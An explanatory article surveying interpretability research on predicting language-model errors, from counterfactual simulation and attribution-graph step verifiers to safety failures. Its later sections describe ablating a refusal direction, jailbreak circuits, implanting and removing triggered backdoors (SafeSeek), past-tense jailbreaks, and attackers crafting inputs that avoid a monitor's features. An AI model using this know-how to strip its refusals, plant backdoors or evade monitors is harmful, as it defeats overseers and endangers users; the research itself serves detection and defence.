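Researchers who adjust the method after seeing the new inputs are no longer testing it on unfamiliar ones. The shift in step 3 is also necessary because several explanations may fit the familiar inputs equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data includes doctors who are all men, and no other men. A neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine could be responding to the profession or to the sex. Researchers can tell which only by testing sentences that separate the two.

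There are three common ways to measure how good the warnings are. One is AUROC, here the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher warning score *s* than a random right one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}})$$

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, and it doesn't show how the detector performs at any particular threshold. The other two measures do:

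- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really wrong.
- The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of right answers that a detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. A detector flags 190 of the wrong answers and 160 of the 800 right ones. Its false-alarm rate at 95% detection is 160 / 800, or 20%, and its precision is 190 / 350, or 54%. The same detector would have lower precision if errors were rarer.

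### Finding a causal variable

Huang and colleagues base their warnings on causal variables, the intermediate quantities in a proposed algorithm that the model represents and uses. In the name task, one such variable is whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. Patching the whole residual stream vector at one position would transfer this variable along with everything else the vector encodes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for a subspace, a small set of directions within the vector, that encodes only the variable.

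The search uses pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. For example:

- The base prompt is "Then, Mary and John were working at the store. John decided to give a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the first name.
- The source prompt is "Then, Alice and Bob were working at the school. Alice decided to give a book to". The answer is "Bob", the second name.

If the base prompt had the source prompt's value of the variable, the algorithm would output the second name in the base prompt, "John". DAS trains the subspace to produce this result:

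1. Save the model's internal vector from both prompts, at the same layer and at a matching position.
2. Replace the part of the base vector that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the source vector.
3. Let the model finish the base prompt, and measure the probability it gives to "John".
4. Adjust the subspace to raise that probability, and repeat with many other pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.

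If the rows of the matrix *Q* are the directions of the subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the swap in step 2 is:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

For example, suppose the base vector is (3, 1), the source vector is (−2, 5), and the subspace is the first coordinate. The swap replaces 3 with −2, so the new vector is (−2, 1). In the name task, an answer of "John" shows that the swap moved the position, because the model would have answered "Bob" if the swap had moved the name itself.

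Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the answer the algorithm implies. A high score is evidence that the algorithm matches the model on the pairs tested, but *PLOT* (2026) points out that it does not establish an exact match. The average can also hide a group of inputs on which the algorithm fails, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for subsets of inputs within which the swaps work consistently.

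In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, DAS was the best method for locating causal variables, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual numbers in the model's own vectors. For the name task in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues used a 256-dimensional subspace and found the causal variable at the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 9–12.

### Turning the variable into a warning

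Counterfactual simulation copies the variable's value from a test prompt into verified prompts, which are familiar prompts the model has already answered correctly. If the model computed the variable properly, its value should also work in these other prompts.

One of Huang and colleagues' shifts replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets. Take the test prompt "Then, Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the school. Du Fu decided to give a book to", and suppose the model answers "Li Bai", the first name. The method would then:

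1. Save the contents of the subspace at the second "Du Fu".
2. Insert them into a verified prompt in which Mary and John are working and Mary gives the drink. The model normally answers "John", the second name.
3. Check whether the answer changes to "Mary", as it should if the inserted value means "first".
4. Repeat with other verified prompts.

With *k* verified prompts, the score is the share that give the expected answer:

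$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_i = \text{expected}_i]$$

If 19 of 20 verified prompts switch to their first name, the score is 0.95 and the model's answer, "Li Bai", is probably right. If only 11 do, the score is 0.55, so the variable has no clear value and the answer is suspect. Another version uses the probability of the expected words instead of counting matches.

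To know which answer to expect, the researcher needs a value for the variable. Huang and colleagues take it either from the test prompt or from the model's answer to it, and do not say which they used for their scores on the name task. Anyone who can work out the correct value from the prompt can also work out the correct answer, and so would not need a warning. Taking the value from the model's answer avoids this problem but misses some errors. If the model clearly represents "second" and answers "Du Fu", the result of the transplant will match that answer, and the wrong answer will look reliable.

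Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute. Researchers train a linear classifier on verified prompts to read the variable's value from the subspace, then use the probability of the most likely value as the score. A test prompt with probabilities of 0.97 for "first" and 0.03 for "second" gets a high score, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 gets a low score. Value probing also fails to detect errors when the subspace clearly encodes the wrong value.

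### What the tests found

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks:

- Identifying the name that occurs only once.
- Judging whether a price falls between two limits.
- Naming the country a city is in.
- Answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects.
- Following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, when asked which book a passage comes from.

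Each task had two shifts, chosen because they lowered the model's accuracy. The drop ranged from 1 percentage point for longer Harry Potter passages to 27 points for a reworded version of the name task. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The table compares AUROCs for three of the tasks on familiar inputs and under one distribution shift per task. "Confidence" is the best of the four versions tested, and the ordinary probe reads the residual stream at the last prompt token.

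| Inputs | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Names, Chinese poets | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Prices, lira instead of dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| MMLU, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| MMLU, with a distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |

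The price task shows why testing only on familiar inputs isn't enough. The ordinary probe went from the best of these detectors to the worst when the currency symbol changed. Simulation also got worse, but by much less.

Simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and Huang and colleagues report that it raised average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. The size of the advantage depends on which baseline it is compared with. Their best single baseline averages 0.72 across the ten shifts. Choosing the best baseline for each shift would raise that average to 0.80, but nobody could know in advance which one to choose.

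The most convincing evidence comes from the city task, where the researchers could vary the strength of the shift. Each prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city somewhere else. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and simulation predicted its errors about equally well (AUROC 0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the AUROC for confidence fell to 0.739, while the AUROC for simulation was 0.931.

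Some of the advantage comes from knowing how to read the model's answers. In the price task, the model could write a long explanation before or after its "yes" or "no". Simulation scored 0.856 on the lira prompts when the researchers extracted the yes or no, but 0.624 when they used the probabilities of the first words, which was no better than confidence. They also excluded answers they could not classify as right or wrong, such as "dog" in the name task. These made up less than 10% of outputs, but a user might well consider them failures.

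### Limits of the method

The main limitation is that researchers must already know at least part of the algorithm. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues had a variable for the position of the chosen option, but none for how the model solves problems in law or algebra. This is probably why simulation did no better than confidence on familiar MMLU questions. They argue that partial knowledge is still useful, and the result with the distracting option gives this some support. But the method was most accurate on the name task, where a simple program could check the answer directly.

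With 20 verified prompts, simulation also needs about 20 times as many runs of the model as confidence does, and more if the answer is long. Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much compute. Value probing can stop partway through a single run, but it was usually less accurate.

Simulation is useful when errors are rare because, unlike an ordinary probe, it is not trained on wrong answers. However, the researchers chose the layer by comparing AUROCs on a validation set in which half the answers were wrong. Someone with no examples of errors would have to choose the layer another way.

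Interchange intervention accuracy is an obvious candidate, since it requires only correct answers. Layers and subspaces that scored higher on it generally predicted errors better too, but this relationship no longer held once nearly all swaps succeeded. Some early-layer variables had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. Better localization therefore improves error prediction only up to a point, and researchers still have to find a step at which the model goes wrong.

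The study reports only AUROC, so it doesn't establish how many false alarms a user would face. All of the tests under distribution shift used one model. On familiar city prompts, simulation scored 0.892 versus 0.867 for confidence on the base version of Llama 3 8B, and 0.877 versus 0.649 on Llama 2 13B. No one seems to have independently replicated the results under distribution shift yet.

### Whether a predictive feature has to be causal

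Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules, so a model could check either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that every pair was properly nested. The two rules give different answers on strings such as "())(", which the models did not see in training.

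Some attention heads distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Models with heads that did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. But when the researchers ablated these heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule. A head can therefore indicate which rule a model has learned even if the head suppresses that rule.

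Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models would follow, while Huang and colleagues predicted which answers from one model would be wrong, so the two results do not contradict each other. Researchers can learn what a pattern usually accompanies by comparing many models, but someone checking a single large model rarely has hundreds of similar ones.

Li and colleagues also found a problem for any method that identifies a model's mechanism using familiar inputs. Some one-layer models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly but judged unfamiliar ones only by their first symbol. They could not have used that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule came from a circuit left over from early training, which the models had learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. If so, studying how a model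 handles familiar inputs could miss the circuit that causes its mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

### Tests on newer models

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a contest to test similar predictions on recent reasoning models. Entrants receive an olympiad-level maths problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. In one problem, for example, the organisers can change a triangle's side lengths without changing the method of solution. Half the problems have never appeared online, so a model is less likely to have memorised their answers.

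The organisers tried two simple detectors on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. A detector based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was 69.23% accurate, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a probe at the last token of the problem was 58.37% accurate, with a margin of about 7.5 points. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The difference between the two detectors is uncertain because the margins are wide. Neither uses a causal variable, but they are baselines that a method like simulation would have to beat.

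Simulation would be much harder to apply here than in the name task, because nobody knows what algorithm these models use for olympiad problems. The organisers write out the intermediate steps of a solution for each problem. These steps could serve as candidate variables for DAS, though a model may solve the problem another way. The contest's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists 11 December 2026 as the date of a workshop on the entries.

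## Detecting reasoning and factual errors from attribution graphs

Counterfactual simulation only works if researchers already know part of the model's algorithm. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) introduces circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), which is meant to work without that knowledge. CRV builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and uses a classifier trained to tell the graphs of correct steps from those of wrong ones.

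### One graph per reasoning step

The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It worked through Boolean expressions (combinations of "True" and "False"), arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. CRV handles each step of a solution as follows:

1. Replace every MLP with a per-layer transcoder. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on any token.
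2. Build an attribution graph at the last token of the step, and prune it to the parts that carry most of the influence on the output.
3. Reduce the graph to a fixed list of measurements.
4. Give the measurements to a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Some of the measurements are global, such as the number of active features and the probability of the most likely next token. Others describe how strongly the features activate, how much influence they have, and which layers they are in. The rest are topological, such as the graph's density and the length of the path from the prompt to the output.

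None of these measurements record what a feature represents. The classifier can learn that wrong steps tend to have fewer active features, for example, but it can't detect whether the model multiplied when it should have added.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged whether each step was correct. A program also checked the steps in the Boolean and arithmetic problems, and the researchers kept only those on which both methods agreed. They also discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear how to judge a valid calculation that starts from a wrong number. The GSM8K labels are less certain because they depend only on the larger model.

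### How well the graphs separate right from wrong

CRV beat every baseline on all three tasks. The best baseline in the table varies from one entry to another.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps labelled wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, CRV | 0.7587 | 0.9247 | 0.7017 |
| AUROC, best baseline | 0.5881 | 0.7645 | 0.6255 |
| False-alarm rate at 95% detection, CRV | 79.17% | 37.09% | 79.61% |
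| False-alarm rate at 95% detection, best baseline | 88.42% | 63.33% | 86.34% |

The probability of the most likely token had the highest AUROC of the baselines on Boolean problems. Energy, a score calculated from all the logits, had the highest on the other two tasks.

The probes were surprisingly weak, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56. Their input was the average of the model's internal vectors over the whole step. For Boolean problems and GSM8K, they worked best on the token embeddings, which the model has not yet processed, so these probes could use little more than which words the step contained. A better probe might close some of the gap.

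CRV also used the output probability and entropy, which the researchers tested as separate baselines. These two measurements don't explain most of its advantage, since its AUROC on arithmetic was still 0.8962 without any of the global measurements.

By default, CRV builds its graph after the model finishes writing a step, so it detects mistakes the model has already made. Zhao and colleagues also tried building the graph at the end of the previous step. This gave AUROCs of 0.6866 on Boolean problems, 0.8595 on arithmetic and 0.7032 on GSM8K. These scores were still better than the baselines' scores, even though the baselines used the finished step. This is the study's best evidence that graphs can predict an error before it appears.

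### Why rare errors produce so many false alarms

A good AUROC can still mean very poor warnings when errors are rare. If a share *p* of steps are wrong and the detector catches 95% of them at a false-alarm rate of *a*, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + a\,(1-p)}$$

Of 10,000 Boolean steps, about 20 are wrong. To catch 19 of them, CRV would also flag 79.17% of the 9,980 correct steps, or about 7,900. Only 0.24% of its warnings would be right, barely better than the 0.2% that someone would get by flagging steps at random. The same calculation for all three tasks gives:

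| Per 10,000 steps | Wrong steps | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 20 | 19 | 7,901 | 0.24% |
| Arithmetic | 120 | 114 | 3,664 | 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 660 | 627 | 7,436 | 7.8% |

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all detection rates, is 28.92% for arithmetic, 14.3% for GSM8K and 0.97% for Boolean problems. CRV could therefore help someone choose a short list of suspicious arithmetic steps to check, but it would be of little use on Boolean problems at most thresholds.

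The 0.2% figure probably understates how often the model goes wrong. On Boolean expressions with ten operators, its final answer was wrong 21.6% of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that requiring two labelling methods to agree tended to remove ambiguous wrong steps. In practice, errors would be more common and precision higher, but the detector would also have to classify the ambiguous mistakes that the test left out.

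In a two-dimensional projection of the GSM8K measurements, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the much wider spread of correct ones, so the false alarms are not simply due to a badly chosen threshold. Some correct steps lay in a region with no wrong steps. CRV may therefore be better at identifying steps that are safe to ignore than at identifying mistakes.

### What the classifier learned

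If the graphs revealed a general sign of faulty reasoning, a classifier trained on one task should work on another. Mostly, it did not. These are the AUROCs for each combination:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.7587 | 0.6959 | 0.4437 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6158 | 0.9247 | 0.5704 |
| GSM8K | 0.4577 | 0.5511 | 0.7017 |
| All three | 0.6518 | 0.9051 | 0.7062 |
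| Best baseline | 0.5881 | 0.7645 | 0.6255 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the energy baseline, which needs no training, even though both tasks involve calculation. The classifier trained on Boolean problems did worse than guessing on GSM8K. Only the classifier trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean problems beat the baseline.

Training on all three tasks restored performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, though not on Boolean problems. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error, but the training data included every task, so the experiment did not test it on unfamiliar ones. To use CRV on a new kind of problem, someone would have to collect and label mistakes made on such problems. At the Boolean error rate, they would need to label about 500 steps to find each mistake.

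Measurements of feature activity and influence helped more than topological measurements, which describe routes through the graph. Leaving out the topological measurements lowered AUROC on arithmetic from 0.9247 to 0.9089. Leaving out the activity and influence measurements instead lowered it to 0.8831 and raised the false-alarm rate from 37.09% to 49.07%.

Much of the signal therefore seems to come from how active and influential the features are. The three groups of measurements probably overlap, so removing one at a time does not show how well each would do alone. A classifier that used only feature activations would be a useful comparison because it would not need a graph.

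Building the graphs also takes a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues say that CRV needs orders of magnitude more than the baselines, and they present it as a research tool rather than a practical way to check answers.

### Correcting an error through one feature

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to investigate individual mistakes. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached the correct answer, 147.

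In another example, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model reached 41 and then subtracted it from −1 to get −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made the model multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave −41.

The researchers conclude that the error signatures play a causal role. These two examples better support a narrower claim, that a graph can help locate a feature involved in a particular mistake. The classifier uses summary statistics, but the interventions changed a single feature that the researchers had interpreted. They also had to suppress multiplication in one case and amplify it in the other, so a strong multiplication feature is not a warning sign by itself.

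### Wrong answers from retrieved documents

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of error in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model may still answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. The researchers combined the features at each token, so their graphs show which words influence which others.

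They compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three benchmarks, whose questions require facts from several passages. The graphs for wrong answers had fewer connections, their longest path was shorter, and influence was more concentrated on a single token. Wrong answers also relied more on early layers, while right answers relied more on layers 8–18. The differences between graphs were similar on all three benchmarks, and the researchers report consistent results for Qwen-3 8B. This is more encouraging than CRV's poor transfer, but all three benchmarks test the same kind of question, and comparing average graphs is easier than using a detector trained on one benchmark to find errors on another.

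Guo and colleagues then trained a neural network to classify the graphs, using half of the answers for training and validation and half for testing. On average, its accuracy was 11.53% higher than a baseline in which the model judged whether its own answer was right. They do not specify whether this is a difference in percentage points or a relative gain. They compared the detector with no other baseline, so the result does not show that graphs detect errors better than a probe or the probability of the answer.

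The paper's labels come from a second language model, which checked only whether each answer was correct. The paper calls wrong answers "unfaithful", which suggests that the first model did not use the documents properly. But a correct answer would count as faithful even if the first model recalled it from memory without using the documents.

Rare errors are less of a problem on a set of 667 questions that came with both relevant and irrelevant passages, because the model answered only 56.5% of them correctly. In the first eight layers, the words of the question influenced each other less when the answer was wrong, and they had more influence on answer words that matched the retrieved text.

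The researchers tried to correct this pattern by changing attention weights. In early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, they multiplied the attention linking the question to the words the model generated by 1.5. Accuracy rose to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 correct answers. This supports their diagnosis, but they tested the change on the same questions that had led them to it. They also compared it only with the unmodified model, so other changes to attention might have helped as much.

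### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Models also invent facts when no documents are involved. In 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed an explanation based on features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, because features for the assistant's role in a conversation activate "can't answer" features, and features for names in general activate "unknown name" features. When the model recognises a name, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model answer as if it knew something it did not, or decline when it did know.

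The model can fabricate an answer when it recognises a name but can't recall the relevant fact. The researchers found some evidence of this when they asked the model for a paper by a particular author and it named a real paper by other people. The author's name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, but the model could not recall any of the author's papers.

This account does not directly provide a way to detect errors. A detector that used recognition as a sign of knowledge would miss the misattributed paper, because the model recognised the author's name. "I don't know" features can also be active when the model is able to answer correctly. In another Anthropic example, a model correctly answered a question about the square root of 27, but these features became active on the same question when the model was told it was speaking as a preschool student.

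*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2025) provides further evidence for the mechanism. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find directions that distinguish entities the model can recall facts about from those it can't. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew. This shows that recognition affects refusal, but not that it predicts which answers the model will invent. To test that, researchers would have to measure recognition before the model answers new questions, then compare how accurately recognition and the model's confidence predict invented answers.

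The result would also depend on what counts as a fabrication. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which links fabrication to the kind of relation a question asks about, counts any specific answer as a hallucination, even if it is hedged or happens to be correct. This rule makes sense when the model cannot know the answer, but on ordinary questions it would credit a detector for flagging correct answers.

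### Web agents that invent page elements

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues tested whether they could predict a fabrication before the model wrote anything (*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, 2026). They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a web agent, which carries out tasks on websites by choosing actions such as clicking a link. The prompt listed the available actions at each step, but the model sometimes chose one that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist. These fabrications made up 32.6% of the 2,071 actions in their data.

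This study used probes, patching and steering instead of attribution graphs. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80. The data split kept all actions from the same task together, so the probe was not tested on tasks it had seen in training. The study did not compare the probe with the model's confidence.

Finding a circuit was much harder. Patching indicated that the list of actions influenced the choice, but not what about the list led the model to invent an action. The source of the information also varied, because in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same element before and could copy it from its own history, even when the researchers corrupted the list.

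They also had difficulty making matched prompts. When they removed a valid action from the list, the model invented one in only 38% of cases. In the rest, it chose a different action, and the two runs soon reached different pages and had too little in common for patching between them.

Changing the identified components had little effect. The best combination of attention heads and MLPs corrected 8.9% of invented actions and turned 2.4% of valid actions into invented ones. Steering along a probe's direction just before the model named the page element corrected 85.4% of invented actions and spoiled 7.0% of valid ones. The true rate is uncertain because this was the best result from several positions, layers and strengths, and the test probably included only about 41 invented actions, judging from the percentages.

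The probe's direction also depended on the format of the prompt. Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list and asked for answers in the new format. The same steering then corrected only 58.1% of invented actions, and the probes' AUROC fell substantially. A developer who relied on such a probe would have to retest it after even a small change to the agent's prompt.

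## Predicting safety failures

Safety failures are harder to predict than wrong answers, partly because they are rare, so a larger share of a detector's warnings are false alarms. If one response in 10,000 is unsafe and a detector catches 95% of the unsafe responses but also flags 1% of the safe ones, fewer than 1% of its warnings will be correct.

Researchers also don't know the correct algorithm for deciding which requests a model should refuse, or whether an agent has gone beyond what its user authorised. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, could test whether a model had computed the position of a name because they knew that the answer depended on that position.

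The inputs may also be adversarial, since many people look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Barez and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew which features a monitor tracks could look for inputs that don't activate them. A detector that works on ordinary unfamiliar prompts may therefore fail on prompts chosen to defeat it.

Finally, a circuit usually covers one prediction, while an agent may take thousands of steps. If each step had an independent chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in *n* steps would be:

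$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step and the steps are independent, it has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 5,000 steps. Real steps aren't independent, because an early mistake stays in the agent's history and can influence later decisions. A series of actions can also be harmful even when each one looks harmless, so a graph of any single step might show nothing wrong.

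### A direction that controls refusal

Most work on the internal mechanisms of safety concerns refusal. The best-known result identifies a direction in the model's activations rather than a circuit. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) derived one vector for each of several chat models by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction from the residual stream largely stopped them refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

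These experiments show that the direction controls refusal, but they don't identify which components write it or why a particular prompt fails to trigger it. They also don't test a forecast. To make one, a researcher would measure how strongly the direction is present before the model answers a new prompt. If *h* is the residual stream and *r* is the refusal direction, the score is:

$$s = \frac{r \cdot h}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

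A low refusal score is a warning only when the request is harmful, because harmless requests should produce low scores too. A monitor therefore also needs a separate way to recognise harm. This may be possible, because earlier work cited in *ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) found that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, lack of ability, and vague requests. The directions differed, but those for safety and content-policy refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

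Steering along any of these directions nevertheless produced a similar trade-off, in which the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers attributed this to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, plus features specific to each kind that shape how the model words its refusal. A monitor that read only the shared core could therefore detect that a model was about to refuse, but not whether it was refusing because the request was harmful.

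### Refusal that weakens before the answer

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, which gives refusal more time to weaken. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a linear probe to track refusal at each token. In many poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's refusal score stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers infer that these models recognise the harm but that something suppresses the refusal. They also intervened on attention heads and found a small set that reduced refusal.

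The pattern showed up in the probe's outputs, and the interventions on heads helped explain it. A sudden drop would be a useful warning because it comes before any harmful text, but how useful depends on how often the same drop precedes a safe answer. A monitor that checked only the prompt, or only the first half of the reasoning, would miss the drop.

In the same study, training on examples chosen by the size of the drop improved safety about as much as the usual safety training, with 1.7% of the data. This suggests that the size of the drop helps identify relevant cases, although choosing useful training examples is easier than predicting which answers will be unsafe.

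### Circuits for giving in to a jailbreak

In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that makes a model comply with a jailbreak. They studied the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-chat on two sets of adversarial prompts, one about hacking and theft and the other covering a broader range of harmful requests. They used 100 prompts to search for the circuit and 50 others to test the result.

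The researchers used learned masks to find circuits because edge attribution patching did poorly when the circuit contained fewer than 10% of the model's edges. Their circuits contained 5% of about 1.6 million edges, or roughly 80,000. They removed the circuit while the model chose the first token of its answer, then let the intact model finish. They expected that without the circuit the model would not begin with "Sure" and would go on to refuse.

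The comparison was a random first token, which also disrupts an answer that would have started with "Sure":

| First token chosen by | Refusals, hacking and theft | Refusals, broader set |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28% | 30% |
| Model without the circuit for one answer token | 36% | 54% |
| Model without the circuit for three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

Mehrbod and colleagues say this reduces successful attacks by up to 80%. But a random token produced refusals on 30% of the same prompts, so the circuit accounts for at most 50 percentage points of the reduction.

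The prompts were new, so the result applies beyond the examples used in the search. However, it shows the effect of an intervention, and despite its title, the paper does not test detection in the usual sense. A detector must not flag harmless requests, and the study reports no false-alarm rate for them. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not check performance on ordinary tasks. Models without the circuit often repeated tokens, nearly always produced the same output, and wrote nonsense when generating a whole answer. Part of the effect may therefore come from general damage that makes "Sure" less likely.

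### SafeSeek's backdoor and alignment circuits

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched for circuits behind two kinds of safety behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One was a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. The other was the models' ordinary refusal of harmful requests.

For the backdoors, the researchers learned two masks together:

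1. One mask selects a large "clean" part of the model, which should behave normally whether or not the trigger is present.
2. The other selects a small backdoor circuit, which should produce the implanted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise.
3. A penalty keeps the clean part large, the backdoor circuit small, and the overlap between them low.

Learning the masks took 100 examples and about 30 minutes. The researchers implanted three backdoors in each model, which made it refuse ordinary requests, comply with harmful ones, or misclassify news stories. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after they removed everything outside the clean part. "New data" means a different set of prompts with the same trigger.

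| Model and backdoor | Units removed | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusing | 0.42% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.4% |
| Llama, complying with harm | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Llama, misclassifying | 0.14% | 100.0% → 15.2% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusing | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, complying with harm | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
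| Qwen, misclassifying | 0.08% | 100.0% → 10.9% | 100.0% → 6.6% |

Removing very few units disabled most of the backdoors on new data and slightly lowered scores on general tests. In Llama, MMLU accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The misclassification backdoor was harder to disable and still worked on 30.1% of new inputs in Llama. Its trigger was a poetic writing style, whereas the other two backdoors used fixed strings of text.

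Yu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities, but their own figures make this doubtful. The small circuit that reproduced the refusing backdoor by itself contained about 1.7% of Llama's units and 6.8% of Qwen's, far more than the share they had to remove to disable the backdoor. They report an overlap of about the same size between this circuit and the clean part, so nearly all the units that were enough to run the backdoor must have remained in the model after the backdoor stopped working. "The backdoor circuit" could therefore refer to two quite different sets of units: those that are enough to run the backdoor and those whose removal disables it.

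A search for an alignment circuit in Llama found that refusal depends on a small fraction of the model's components. Removing 3.03% of its heads and 0.79% of its neurons raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0.8% to 96.9%. On a separate benchmark of harmful agent tasks, the share rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. MMLU accuracy fell by 5.5 points, so general ability mostly survived.

The circuit that the researchers isolated as sufficient for refusal had a different make-up, with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons. It complied with no harmful requests, but a circuit that refused everything or wrote gibberish would get the same result. The researchers met this problem in a variant of the backdoor experiment, where the backdoor's success rate and the model's score on school maths problems both fell to 0%. They attributed the backdoor's failure to the model's collapse.

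SafeSeek also includes a way to fine-tune a model with less damage to its safety. After helpfulness training with this method, the model gave harmless responses to about 94% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 89.3% after a standard fine-tuning method and 95% before training. But the paper contradicts itself about how the technique works, which leaves opposite explanations of why it preserves safety. The method section describes training only the safety circuit, while the abstract describes leaving that circuit out of the training.

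The backdoor results have a more basic limit as evidence about prediction, because the search requires examples of the trigger and the behaviour it causes, so someone must already have discovered the backdoor. The tests on new data show that the circuit matters beyond the original prompts, but not that an auditor could use the method to find a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### ASGuard and the past-tense weakness

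ASGuard is a defence against one known weakness. Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but comply when the same request is in the past tense, perhaps because it then resembles a question about history. Park and colleagues looked for heads associated with this weakness in four open models:

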